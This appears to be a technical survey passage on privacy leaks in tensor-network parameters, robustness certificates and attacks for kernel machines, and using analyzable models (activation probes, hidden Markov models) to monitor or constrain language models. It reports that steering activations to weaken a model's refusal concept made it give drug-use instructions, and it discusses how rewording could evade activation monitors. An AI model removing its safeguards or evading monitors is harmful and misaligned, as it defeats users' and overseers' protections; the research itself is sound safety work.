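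A model's parameters can reveal facts about its training data that have no effect on its predictions. Suppose a neuron in a model trained on patient data multiplies an irrelevant input by a weight $w$ and adds a constant $b$. If the input was 1 for every patient, these terms always added up to $w+b$. Training pushes that sum towards zero, so $w$ and $b$ tend to end up with opposite signs. If the input was always −1, training pushes $b-w$ towards zero, and they tend to have the same sign. Anyone who can see the two signs can therefore guess which value the patients shared.

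Pozas-Kerstjens, Hernández-Santana and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-preserving machine learning with tensor networks*, described this leak in matrix product states and a way to close it. Because of gauge freedom, many parameter settings give the same function, and which one training reaches depends partly on the data. The team constructed a canonical form that assigns a single setting to each function, apart from a negligible set of exceptions. Replacing the trained parameters with this form leaves the predictions unchanged. The team proved that any attack on the new parameters has an equally accurate counterpart that uses only the model's outputs.

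The test used records of COVID-19 cases from Argentina and Colombia. The models predicted whether a patient had died or recovered with about 85% accuracy. One input was whether the report date was odd or even, which is unrelated to the outcome. The attacker tried to infer from a model's parameters whether most of its training cases had odd or even dates, and could practise on thousands of models with known answers.

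When 80% of the cases were of one kind, the attack was right about 78% of the time, both for neural networks and for matrix product states left as training produced them. The matrix product structure therefore gives no protection by itself. Putting the states into the standard canonical form, which uses singular value decompositions, lowered the attack's accuracy to about 56%. That form leaves some signs undetermined, and those signs still contained some information about the data. With the new canonical form, or with the signs chosen at random, the attack did no better than guessing.

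The matrix product state had only 40 parameters and the neural network only 614, but the proof doesn't depend on model size. The attack targeted a property of the whole dataset, not whether a particular person was in it.

### Attacks that remain possible

By the theorem, publishing the parameters is no riskier than letting people query the model as often as they like, but the theorem doesn't limit what they can learn from those queries. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues tested how much queries can reveal on LORIS, a logistic regression model for immunotherapy response available on a US government website. They used the website's answers to reconstruct the model's coefficients approximately, and their attack then assigned 99% probability to the group of patients that LORIS had been trained on.

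They then attacked many models trained on different combinations of six patient groups. The attacker had to say which groups were in the training data, so random guessing would be right half the time. To protect a model, the team rounded its outputs to two levels, fitted a matrix product state to them, and randomised the gauge. For comparison they used differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one person's record affects the model. The table gives the share of correct answers for three kinds of access. The last column is the AUC on the largest group, the probability that the model ranks a patient who responded above one who didn't.

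| Model | Yes/no answers | Numerical scores | Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82% | 91% | 93% | 0.74 |
| with differential privacy ($\varepsilon=10$) | 72% | 78% | 64% | 0.73 |
| as a matrix product state | 67% | 82% | 51% | 0.68 |
| Neural network | 74% | 86% | 63% | 0.77 |
| with differential privacy ($\varepsilon\approx10$) | 59% | 67% | 50% | 0.66 |
| as a matrix product state | 58% | 62% | 51% | 0.68 |

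As the theory predicts, the parameters of the matrix product states did not help the attacker, but the numerical scores did, especially for the models that imitated a logistic regression. An attacker who knew about the imitation could also query the matrix product state, reconstruct the coefficients of the original regression and attack those, with a success rate of 75%. Rounding the outputs to ten levels instead of two raised this to 81%.

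At this setting, the matrix product state did slightly better than differential privacy for neural networks, but for logistic regression it lost more accuracy and leaked more through the scores. Differential privacy also comes with a guarantee that covers the outputs, although making that guarantee strong enough to be meaningful, with $\varepsilon=1$, lowered the AUC of the logistic regression to 0.58. Rounding protects the outputs without such a proof, and the team tested that protection only against its own attacks.

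The matrix product state protected small groups better than logistic regression did. The team tested whether an attacker could tell if the smallest group, of 35 patients, had been added to a training set of 964. With logistic regressions averaged over repeated training runs, as LORIS was, the attacker was right every time from the parameters. With the matrix product state, the attacker was right 50% of the time from the parameters and 58% from the scores. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues point out that one can also train a tensor network with differential privacy and then put it into canonical form, which would protect individual records as well as remove any traces left in the parameters.

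## What can be guaranteed about a kernel machine's outputs?

Given a kernel machine's weights, anyone can prove a bound on how much its output can change near a given input. The proof takes one line and works for every kernel machine, but the bound is often too loose to be useful when the machine has learned from many examples. Engineers who control equipment with kernel methods want instead a bound on how far the predictions can be from the truth. Such bounds exist, but they require an assumption about the true function that no finite amount of data can confirm.

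### The basic certificate

The output of a kernel machine is an inner product, $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, and its RKHS norm is the length of $w$. The difference between two outputs is therefore $w\cdot(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))$. An inner product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\lVert f\rVert\,d(x,x'),\qquad d(x,x')=\sqrt{k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x')}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two inputs in feature space. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, proves the result and describes it as folklore. The norm is easy to compute from the weights, and the distance is easy to compute from the kernel.

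The earlier machine, with training points at 0 and 2 and labels +1 and −1, has a norm of 1.52. Its output at 0 is 1, so the class can't change until the output has fallen by 1. That requires a feature-space distance of at least 1/1.52, or about 0.66. With this Gaussian kernel, a step of length $r$ covers a feature-space distance of $\sqrt{2-2e^{-r^2/2}}$, which reaches 0.66 at $r\approx0.70$. Every input within 0.70 of 0 therefore has the same class as 0. The true boundary is at 1, so the certificate is correct but leaves out the last 0.30. The certificate is tighter at 0.5, where the output is 0.645, the certified radius is 0.43 and the boundary is 0.5 away.

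For a classifier with several classes, the same argument applies to the difference between two class scores.

The certified feature-space distance also can't exceed 1 when $k(x,x)=1$, as with the Gaussian kernel, because the output can't exceed the norm. For a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$, this limits the certified radius in input space to $1.18\sigma$, whatever the training data.

### Why the certificate weakens

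The norm is one number for the whole function, so a steep patch anywhere shrinks the certified radius everywhere. Suppose we add two training points at 10 and 10.5 with opposite labels, perhaps because one is mislabelled. They are too far away to affect the output near 0, and the boundary stays at 1. But the norm rises from 1.52 to 4.40, and the certified radius at 0 falls from 0.70 to 0.23.

A ridge penalty of 0.1 brings the radius back up to 0.35, because it flattens the steep pair more than the gentle one. On the original two-point machine, the same penalty does not change the radius, because the radius depends only on the ratio of the output to the norm, and the penalty shrinks both by 10%.

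Adding clean data also weakens the certificate. With a hundred copies of the original pair, spaced far apart, the norm is 15.2 and the radius at 0 is only 0.066. The first kernel certificate in this text, which adds up the largest possible slope of every term, would give a much smaller radius of 0.007, because that sum grows in proportion to the number of pairs while the norm grows only with its square root.

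Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, describe how the norm generally behaves when a kernel machine fits its data exactly. The norm never falls as data are added. If the data come from a function in the kernel's RKHS, the norm levels off at that function's own norm; otherwise, it grows without limit. Random label errors also make it grow without limit, because examples that are closer and closer together still have conflicting labels.

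The guarantees depend on the kernel as much as on the data. The function $|x|$ on the interval from −1 to 1 has a norm of about 1.53 under the roughest kernel that Wenzel and colleagues tested, but an infinite norm under the next smoother one, which can't reproduce the sharp corner. Rougher kernels give more functions a finite norm, but they certify smaller radii. When the output is a tenth of the norm, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 certifies a radius of 0.10, while the Laplace kernel $e^{-|x-z|}$, which recursive feature machines often use, certifies a radius of 0.005.

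Those machines also stretch the input space, so their certified radius depends on direction. If the learned matrix has eigenvalues 6 and 1, a radius of 0.7 in the stretched space corresponds in the original space to about 0.29 along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 6 and 0.7 along the other.

### Bounding the error of a prediction

The certificate concerns only the machine's own output, so it needs no assumptions about the world and holds even if that output is wrong. An engineer who has measured a robot's behaviour at a few settings usually wants to know how the robot will behave at the others, which the certificate does not guarantee.

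A Gaussian process is a common tool for this. It treats the unknown function as random, and for every input it returns a standard deviation as well as the kernel ridge regression prediction. If the measurements are exact, the unknown function $g$ and the prediction $f$ satisfy

$$|g(x)-f(x)|\le P(x)\sqrt{B^2-\lVert f\rVert^2}$$

where $B$ is an upper limit on the norm of $g$. The factor $P(x)$ depends only on the kernel and on where the measurements are, and it grows with distance from them.

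Suppose exact measurements at 0 and 2 give +1 and −1, as in the two-point machine. The prediction at 1 is 0, and $P(1)\approx0.59$. The true value at 1 lies between −0.77 and 0.77 if the norm bound $B$ is 2, and between −1.53 and 1.53 if $B=3$. The two measurements fit either bound equally well, and rule out only norms below 1.52.

Real measurements contain noise, which adds a second term. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, derive bounds that hold for all inputs at once with a chosen probability, such as 99%. They make three main assumptions:

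1. The kernel is known, and the true function belongs to its RKHS.
2. A limit $B$ on the true function's norm is known.
3. The noise belongs to a known class.

Most earlier bounds required noise whose extreme values are about as rare as a normal distribution's. Teutsch and colleagues also cover noise with heavier tails, including noise for which only the variance is limited, but the bounds become much wider. Their proof covers the input space with a grid and bounds what happens between grid points. With 2,500 grid points and a 1% chance of failure, the factor that multiplies the noise level is about 5.3 for nearly normal noise and about 707 if only the variance is limited. Wrongly assuming nearly normal noise could therefore produce a bound that is far too narrow.

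### Safe optimisation, and what happens when the norm is wrong

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses error bounds to tune equipment without trying a dangerous setting. It starts from a few settings that the engineer knows to be safe and measures their performance. It fits a Gaussian process to the results, computes a lower bound on performance at every other setting, and tries only those whose lower bound is above a safety threshold. Each new measurement can add to the settings it may try.

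Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, found that this guarantee usually does not hold in practice. As far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced the proved bound with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations, so the proof no longer applies. They showed that such rules can fail badly even on fairly easy problems. In their tests, an implementation with the proper bound stayed safe when it had a valid limit on the norm, but an invalid limit led to significant safety violations. They know of no way to derive a valid limit from what engineers normally know about their equipment.

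LoSBO drops the norm from the safety argument. It requires limits on the function's slope and on the noise, and uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to try next. A wrong slope limit would also be dangerous, but a slope has a physical meaning (how much the performance can change per unit of a setting), so an engineer can often estimate the limit from physics or a detailed simulation.

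Many control methods still assume the norm limit. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) takes it as a known number, and *Dual-quaternion learning control for autonomous vehicle trajectory tracking with safety guarantees* (2026) also relies on a bounded norm. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a standard technical condition. If the kernel is unsuitable, that paper's guarantee covers only the best approximation the kernel allows. Its method still violated safety constraints during training when no available action satisfied them. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) calls the problem of finding a valid limit "largely unsolved".

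Some researchers try to estimate the norm from data. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak and colleagues deliberately overestimate it and prove that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. Wenzel and colleagues, who include Tokmak, point out that such proofs treat the unknown function as random, which suits few control problems because the machine being controlled has one fixed response.

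The paper's own method takes samples on finer and finer grids and tracks the norm of the fitted function. For common kernels, theory describes how quickly this norm should level off, so the method fits a curve of that form and uses its limit as the estimate. A second version is meant to give an upper bound on the norm. For $\sin(2\pi x)$ with the smoothest kernel, the estimate was 64.73 and the upper bound 65.03, against a true norm of 64.69.

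They also tried the method on a controller for a chemical reactor, where the estimated norm was about 46. They fitted a kernel machine to 50 samples, checked the resulting error bound on a 100-by-100 grid, and found no violations. This is encouraging, but the method needs noise-free samples, and it only suits problems with a few inputs because a fine grid in many dimensions is too large. It also extrapolates from finite data, so the result is an estimate and not a proved bound, which would never be too low. In one test, the supposed upper bound was 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880, though an error that small hardly matters in practice.

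### Verifiers for support vector machines and Gaussian processes

Certifying a trained classifier does not require the norm of an unknown function, and a method that follows the classifier's calculation step by step can improve on the basic certificate. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) presents such a tool, SAVer. A support vector machine is a kernel machine whose training leaves most of the weights at zero. The examples with nonzero weights are its support vectors.

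SAVer replaces each input with the range of values an attacker could give it, then carries the ranges through the formula. Plain interval arithmetic can give ranges that are too wide. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, it puts $x-x$ between −2 and 2 because it treats the two copies of $x$ as unrelated. SAVer therefore also uses affine forms, which record how much each intermediate result depends on each input and so give exactly 0. In the paper's toy example, a classifier with four support vectors, interval arithmetic put the output between −9.2 and 12.7. That range includes both signs, so it doesn't show whether the class can change. Affine forms put the output between 0.2 and 3.1, which proves that the class can't change because the output is always positive.

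Ranzato and Zanella compared SAVer with DeepPoly, a verifier for neural networks, on the first 100 MNIST test images. Each pixel could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. SAVer proved robustness in 100% of cases for a Gaussian-kernel machine and 96.7% for a polynomial one. DeepPoly proved it in about 80% for a network trained to resist attacks and 10% for an ordinary network. These percentages depend on the verifier as well as the model, because a verifier can fail to prove that a robust model is robust. The comparison is also old, and Ranzato and Zanella read DeepPoly's percentages off published charts. SAVer never needed more than half a second per image, which shows that proofs for small-image kernel classifiers can be quick.

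SAVer could certify a smaller proportion of images as the training set grew, as expected from the growth of the norm. Misclassified images were much harder to certify than correctly classified ones, so a failed proof may be a useful sign that the prediction is doubtful.

Few people have followed this up. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) identified no other verifier for support vector machines. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) introduced another.

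Similar work exists for Gaussian processes. Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, derived a bound on an attacker's ability to turn one confident classification into a different confident one. The bound covers the entire input space. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, aimed to compute the lowest and highest probability that a classifier assigns to a class anywhere in a region around an input. They tested the method on spam emails and part of MNIST.

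Patanè and Blaas (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, extended this to numerical predictions. Their algorithm bounds the output over a region, splits the region where the bound is too loose, and repeats. They prove that the bounds come within any chosen distance of the true minimum and maximum after finitely many steps, and stopping at any time still gives valid bounds. The basic certificate can't be tightened this way because its slack is fixed. However, the number of steps can be very large, since the number of pieces may grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

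### Kernel machines under attack

Most of what researchers know about larger kernel machines comes from attacks, which search for a small change that makes the model misclassify an input. A successful attack proves that the boundary is at least that close, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is farther away. For the two-point machine at 0, a good attack would find a change of just over 1, while the certificate rules out any misclassifying change below 0.70. For real classifiers, the gap between the attack's distance and the certified distance can be very large.

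The broadest comparison so far is *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), by Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues. They trained kernel machines with three loss functions (ridge regression, support vector machines and logistic regression), as well as recursive feature machines and several neural networks. For each type, they picked the version most accurate on unaltered images, attacked it with two gradient-based methods and recorded the lower of the two scores.

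The table shows some of their results on Fashion-MNIST. In the last column, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. LeNet is a small convolutional network, and WideResNet is a much larger one.

| Model | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack (8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6% | 0.02% |
| LeNet | 90.5% | 26.9% |
| Ridge regression, Laplace kernel | 90.3% | 66.3% |
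| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 89.6% | 50.7% |
| Logistic regression, Laplace kernel | 88.2% | 73.0% |
| Logistic regression, Gaussian kernel | 87.0% | 72.3% |

Ridge regression with a Laplace kernel was almost as accurate as LeNet and far more robust. Logistic regression was the most robust but the least accurate on unaltered images.

The most striking result was on KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, with changes of up to 40/255. Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy without adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. With adversarial training, a LeNet kept 28.0% and a fully connected network kept 20.1%, though both had trained against changes of only 16/255.

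The 73.4% may overstate the model's robustness. Ridge regression with the same kind of kernel kept only 12.5%, a surprisingly large gap between two models that differ mainly in their loss function and tuning. One possible cause is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attack, so it fails even though the model is fragile. The usual check is a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs. Yadav and colleagues ran one, and for Gaussian logistic regression it was less effective than the gradient attacks, which suggests no masking. But they report scores for this check only on Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST (another set of digits), not on KMNIST.

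The black-box attack was also rather weak, so its failure is limited evidence of robustness. On KMNIST at 40/255, it left a Laplace-kernel support vector machine with 69% accuracy, while a gradient attack left it with 11%.

In the same study, masking made one random feature classifier look far more robust than it was. These classifiers approximate a kernel machine with a fixed number of randomly chosen features, which makes them faster. The one that approximated the Laplace kernel scored 71% on KMNIST under the gradient attack at 40/255, almost as high as Gaussian logistic regression, but only 8% under the black-box attack. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the very high frequencies among the kernel's random features, and warn against taking its gradient-attack scores at face value. They found no such problem in the Gaussian version.

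### Harder images, tables and feature learning

Kernel machines had a smaller and less consistent advantage on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where the tests covered only five two-class problems, such as aeroplane against frog. They beat a fully connected network on four of the five, by up to 4 percentage points. LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines against attacks that limited the total change to the image, and better against attacks that limited the change to each pixel.

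Results were also mixed on tabular data, where kernel machines are most competitive. With the smallest changes tested, a recursive feature machine kept 63.5% accuracy on a phishing dataset, compared with 42.0% for a neural network and 31.1% for kernel ridge regression. On bank marketing data, kernel ridge regression narrowly beat the network, and the recursive feature machine came last. On census data about income, the network kept 64.2% accuracy, kernel ridge regression 51.2% and the recursive feature machine 38.0%.

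Feature learning usually reduced robustness. On the SVHN house-number photographs, a plain Gaussian kernel classified 62.6% of unaltered images correctly, and feature learning raised this to 82.5%. The resulting recursive feature machine was still slightly more accurate than the plain kernel under changes of 2/255, but at 4/255 its accuracy was 36.1%, against 46.0% for the plain kernel, and at 20/255 it was 9.8%, against 21.3%. Additional rounds of feature learning also lowered robustness with a Laplace kernel. Concentrating on a few directions makes a machine more accurate, but it also lets an attacker succeed with a smaller change along those directions. This makes it harder to combine the accuracy of recursive feature machines with safety guarantees.

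Earlier studies had found kernel machines fragile. In a 2021 master's thesis at MIT, T. T. Wang concluded that support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. Han and Rubinstein found in 2017 that Gaussian support vector machines resisted attacks much better when the kernel was less smooth. Yadav and colleagues attribute their better results to the Laplace kernel and to careful tuning of the Gaussian kernel. On three of the four datasets where they varied smoothness, rougher kernels were more robust. A kernel machine's robustness therefore seems to depend heavily on its settings, so a buyer would have to test the particular machine.

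These scores measure resistance to the attacks that Yadav and colleagues tried. The team acknowledges that the attacks were designed for neural networks and may make kernel machines look more robust than they are, though they think this unlikely. They would have preferred certificates, but they describe certification as hard for neural networks and challenging for kernel machines too, because a kernel machine's decision boundary can curve in complicated ways. So they used repeated attacks to estimate how far individual images are from the boundary. For the median KMNIST image, the estimated distance was nearly twice as large for kernel logistic regression as for the adversarially trained networks.

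The basic certificate can't close this gap. Changing all 784 pixels by 40/255 moves an image a distance of 4.4, but with a Gaussian kernel of width 2 the certificate can cover a distance of at most about 2.4. The limit rises to 4.7 with a width of 4, the widest that the team tried for logistic regression. Certifying a distance of 4.4 with that kernel would require the difference between the top two class scores at the image to be at least 95% of the norm of the difference function. This is possible only if the function is close to a single bump centred on that image, which is not the case for any machine that has learned ten classes from thousands of examples.

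## Can an analyzable model monitor or constrain a large neural network?

An analyzable model can monitor or constrain a large neural network, but most of its guarantees don't extend to the network. The main exception is a guarantee that the output follows a formal rule, such as "the text contains these five words". A hidden Markov model can help enforce such a rule on everything a language model writes. Guarantees about a kernel machine that reads a network's activations cover only what the machine does with those activations, and guarantees about a matrix product state fitted to a network cover only the fitted state.

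### Kernel machines that read activations

A probe is a small model that predicts something about a text, such as whether it is toxic, from the activations the text produces in a larger network. Most probes are linear, so they compute a weighted sum of the activations.

UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and two co-authors built probes from recursive feature machines instead. They worked with 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places, in open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. The method works as follows:

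1. Run a few hundred labelled texts through the network, some with the concept and some without, and record the activations at each layer.
2. At each layer, train a recursive feature machine to predict the label. The directions to which it is most sensitive (the top eigenvectors of its average gradient outer product) become the concept's directions.
3. To detect the concept in a new text, measure how far the text's activations extend along these directions, and combine the measurements from all layers with a second small model.
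4. To steer the network, add a multiple of each layer's top direction to its activations while the network writes.

Finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor.

The table shows how well several detectors performed when applied to Llama 3.3, a network with 70 billion parameters. AgentHarm contains harmful tasks for AI agents, ToxicChat contains toxic messages, and TruthGen contains truthful and untruthful answers. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases caught, and a perfect detector scores 1.

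| Detector | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine, layers combined by linear regression | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.905 |
| Linear regression for both steps | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.906 |
| Logistic regression for both steps | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.907 |
| Llama as judge | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.892 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.127 | 0.544 | 0.899 |

On the first two datasets, reading the activations worked far better than asking a language model to judge the text. The difference on TruthGen was small, and GPT-4o may have had an advantage there because earlier GPT models wrote many of the answers. The lowest judge scores suggest that those judges almost never flagged anything, which a different prompt might have changed. All the judges were 2024 models, so a current one might do much better.

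The kernel machine itself improved detection only slightly. Across the three networks tested, the best detector that used a recursive feature machine beat the best purely linear one by 0.02 to 0.03 on AgentHarm. On the other two datasets, the difference was at most 0.005 in five of six comparisons. On a separate hallucination benchmark, the paper's method beat an earlier detector that relied on the network's self-consistency. A model designed specifically for ToxicChat scored 0.772 there, slightly better than any of the probes.

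Recursive feature machines had a clearer advantage in steering. In one test, the team added a "JavaScript" direction to the activations of two smaller models while asking them to restate a Python program. GPT-4o rated the results, and the directions from recursive feature machines scored higher than those from linear or logistic regression. Principal component analysis, which doesn't fit the labels, never produced a valid translation. The team ran 15 of the programs that had received full marks, and 14 worked. In translation between human languages, all the methods did about equally well.

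UC San Diego also reports that newer and larger models were easier to steer. Steering can remove safeguards as well as add them. When the team weakened a model's concept of refusal, the model gave instructions for using cocaine. The team could not test closed models such as Claude.

### What a guarantee about a probe covers

The basic certificate for kernel machines also applies to a recursive feature machine that reads activations, but it is not exact. A linear probe has an exact certificate. If the probe's score is $f(a)=w\cdot a+b$ for activations $a$, the smallest change in $a$ that can flip its classification has size $|f(a)|/\lVert w\rVert$. With $w=(3,4)$ and a score of 2, that is $2/5=0.4$.

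If a recursive feature machine finds the directions and linear regression then combines the layers, the finished detector is a weighted sum of activations, so the exact formula still applies.

However, an attacker can change the activations only indirectly, by changing the text. A certified distance of 0.4 protects the monitor only if no rewording the attacker might try moves the activations further than that. Proving this requires a worst-case analysis of the network, which is the kind of analysis that using an analyzable model was supposed to avoid. Calculating the monitor's false alarm rate also requires knowing how the network behaves. Even if we could describe the distribution of incoming texts, we would need the distribution of activations the network produces from them, which in practice means running the network on samples.

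It is also unclear what the directions represent. Steering a model along the direction that separates English from Chinese makes it translate, even though the two languages can be told apart by their characters alone. The team calls this link between detection and steering an open question. Without an explanation, nobody can prove that a "dishonesty" direction tracks dishonesty in cases unlike the labelled examples. Further training of the network could also change what its activations mean, so the probe could stop detecting the right thing while its certificate remained mathematically correct.

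### Hidden Markov models that enforce rules

A language model chooses one token at a time, and it has no direct way to calculate whether the text so far is likely to end up satisfying a given rule. Suppose a sentence must contain the word "snow". For each candidate token, the ideal method multiplies the language model's probability by the probability that the finished sentence will satisfy the rule:

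$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\text{rule})\ \propto\ p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;p(\text{rule}\mid x_{<t},x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token and $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. The language model provides the first factor. The second is a sum over every possible continuation, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ continuations of 20 tokens. A hidden Markov model can compute the same sum exactly for its own distribution. Researchers therefore train a hidden Markov model on text generated by the language model and use its sum to estimate the language model's.

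Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, build on earlier systems of this kind. One step of generation might look like this:

| Next token | Language model | Chance of satisfying the rule | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| a | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| snow | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

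The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.25. The word "snow" is four times as likely as before, but the sentence can still continue in other ways. If only one token remained, "the" and "a" would have no chance of satisfying the rule, and "snow" would get a probability of 1.

To calculate the third column, one writes the rule as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the text token by token. The rule "contains snow" needs only two states, "not seen yet" and "seen". Working backwards from the end of the text, one then uses the hidden Markov model to compute, for each combination of hidden state and automaton state, the probability that the text will finish in an accepting state.

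The earlier example of a machine with an alarm sensor shows the calculation. Suppose the rule is "at least one alarm in the next two readings". The chance that the next reading is quiet is 0.74 if the machine is now working and 0.26 if it is faulty. Multiplying by the quiet-reading matrix again gives the chance that both readings are quiet, which is 0.538 for a working machine and 0.106 for a faulty one. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.462 if the machine is now working and 0.894 if it is faulty.

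These numbers don't depend on earlier readings, so the program can compute them once, store them in a table and look them up during generation. The table has one entry for each combination of position, hidden state and automaton state, and it can become very large because complicated rules can require many automaton states. To track which of $k$ required words have appeared, in any order, an automaton needs $2^k$ states, which is 32 for five words but about a million for twenty.

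### Which part is guaranteed

The finished text always satisfies the rule, however poorly the hidden Markov model predicts language. A token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy gets a probability of zero, and at least one other token always remains if the rule could be satisfied at the start and both models, on their own, give every token some probability. Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested this on CommonGen, where a model has to write a sentence that uses given words. Both of their systems based on hidden Markov models satisfied the rule every time, while two earlier methods did so 98.8% and 47.0% of the time.

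This guarantee covers the whole system, including the neural network, without requiring anyone to understand the network's activations, because the check runs after the network, on the actual output.

The automaton alone could provide the same guarantee by blocking every token that leads to a dead end. But the rule might then not affect the text until the last possible moment, and the sentence would end with an awkward "snow". The hidden Markov model predicts what could come later, so the probabilities can be adjusted early enough for the text to read naturally.

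How well it does this depends on how closely it matches the language model, and there is no known guarantee of a close match. Suppose the language model's true probability of satisfying the rule after "the" were 0.02, not 0.2. The correct probability of "snow" would then be about 0.70, but the system would still use 0.40. The text would satisfy the rule either way, but its distribution would differ from the language model's distribution conditioned exactly on the rule.

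The rule also has to be about the text's form. An automaton can check for required words, forbidden phrases or a maximum length, but not whether a statement is true or a plan is harmful. If the rule bans a word, the model can still use a synonym.

### Better lookahead from a neural encoder

Ordinary hidden Markov models make poor use of earlier text. Yidou-Weng and colleagues give the example of a text that begins "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" should make "season" and "game" much less likely as the next word, but it hardly changes the model's predictions.

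Learning to Look Ahead uses the language model to read the earlier text and a hidden Markov model to look ahead. The language model has already turned the text so far into a vector of activations. A small linear layer converts this vector into probabilities for the hidden states, and the hidden Markov model uses them to compute the probability that the rule will hold, as before. In the alarm example, the linear layer would only supply the probability that the machine is working. If that probability is 0.9, the rule holds with probability $0.9\times0.462+0.1\times0.894\approx0.505$.

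This design runs the encoder once per step and updates the hidden-state probabilities for all candidate tokens together. It therefore avoids running the language model again for every candidate token, about 50,000 times per step. It also avoids having a neural network produce a new hidden Markov model for each partial text, which would make the stored table useless. In a detoxification test, generation took 14% longer than with the language model alone, whereas most of the other methods compared took two to 40 times as long.

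Most of the tests used the 2019 model GPT-2 Large. The encoder lowered the hidden Markov model's perplexity by roughly 10–15% overall and by 60% for the very next token. On CommonGen, the encoder raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human-written sentences, from 0.290 to 0.321.

The main bottleneck is that a hidden state can carry only a few bits (10 with 1,024 states). Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that no encoder can remove this limit. Adding states did not help much. A model with 16,384 states and Monarch matrices needed about as much compute as a dense model with 1,024 states, but its perplexity was not clearly better.

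The same method can make toxic text less likely. A simple classifier scores the toxicity of text, and the hidden Markov model estimates the score that the finished text will get. With GPT-2, average toxicity fell from 0.254 to 0.015, while text diversity fell only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.85. Almost all of the drop in toxicity came from the hidden Markov model, since the version without the neural encoder reached 0.016. With Qwen2-VL, a 2-billion-parameter model that writes captions for images, maximum toxicity fell from 0.249 to 0.188, but perplexity rose from 2.36 to 3.56. The system can still produce toxic text, because the classifier can misjudge a sentence and the method only makes high scores less likely.

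### Turning a network into a matrix product state

Another option is to replace the network with an analyzable copy. Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García (2025), in *Tensorization of neural networks for improved privacy and interpretability*, convert a trained network into a matrix product state using only its outputs and a small set of sample inputs. Their algorithm makes one pass along the chain:

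1. Choose sample inputs that resemble the training data, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. At each position, combine the beginning of every sample with the ending of every other sample and with each possible value at the position itself. Run the network on all these combinations and put the outputs in a table.
3. Mix the table's columns at random, then use a singular value decomposition to keep the strongest patterns. The number of patterns kept becomes the bond dimension.
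4. Solve a set of linear equations for the tensor that connects the patterns at one position to those at the next.

Parity shows why a few samples can be enough. Cutting the two even strings 000 and 110 after the first bit gives the beginnings 0 and 1 and the endings 00 and 10. These combine into the strings 000, 010, 100 and 110, for which a network that computes parity correctly returns 1, 0, 0 and 1. The two-by-two table of these outputs has two independent rows, so the bond dimension must be 2, as in the hand-built model.

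The method works best on functions with a small bond dimension. In one test it exactly recovered a quantum state of 500 particles from 12 samples, but that state has a bond dimension of 2. A neural network may not have such a compact form. The algorithm also evaluates the network on inputs that join the beginning of one image to the end of another. These are usually nonsense, so the algorithm relies heavily on how the network responds to inputs unlike any it was trained on.

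Pareja Monturiol and colleagues tried the method on three classification tasks. In "bars and stripes", the network classifies black-and-white patterns as vertical or horizontal. For MNIST, the team shrank the digits to 12 by 12 pixels. In the third task, the network classifies a speaker as a man or a woman from one second of sound. The table gives results with 100 samples.

| Task | Inputs | Network's accuracy | Result of conversion |
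|---|---|---|---|
| Bars and stripes | 144 | 100% | 0.5% of predictions changed |
| Bars and stripes | 400 | 100% | 15.1% of predictions changed |
| MNIST digits | 144 | 98% | 20.7% of predictions changed |
| Voices | 500 | about 82% | accuracy 70–75% |

An older conversion method, which searches for its own sample points, changed 84.1% of the MNIST predictions. On the larger bars and stripes images, it changed 3.9% of the predictions, fewer than the new method did.

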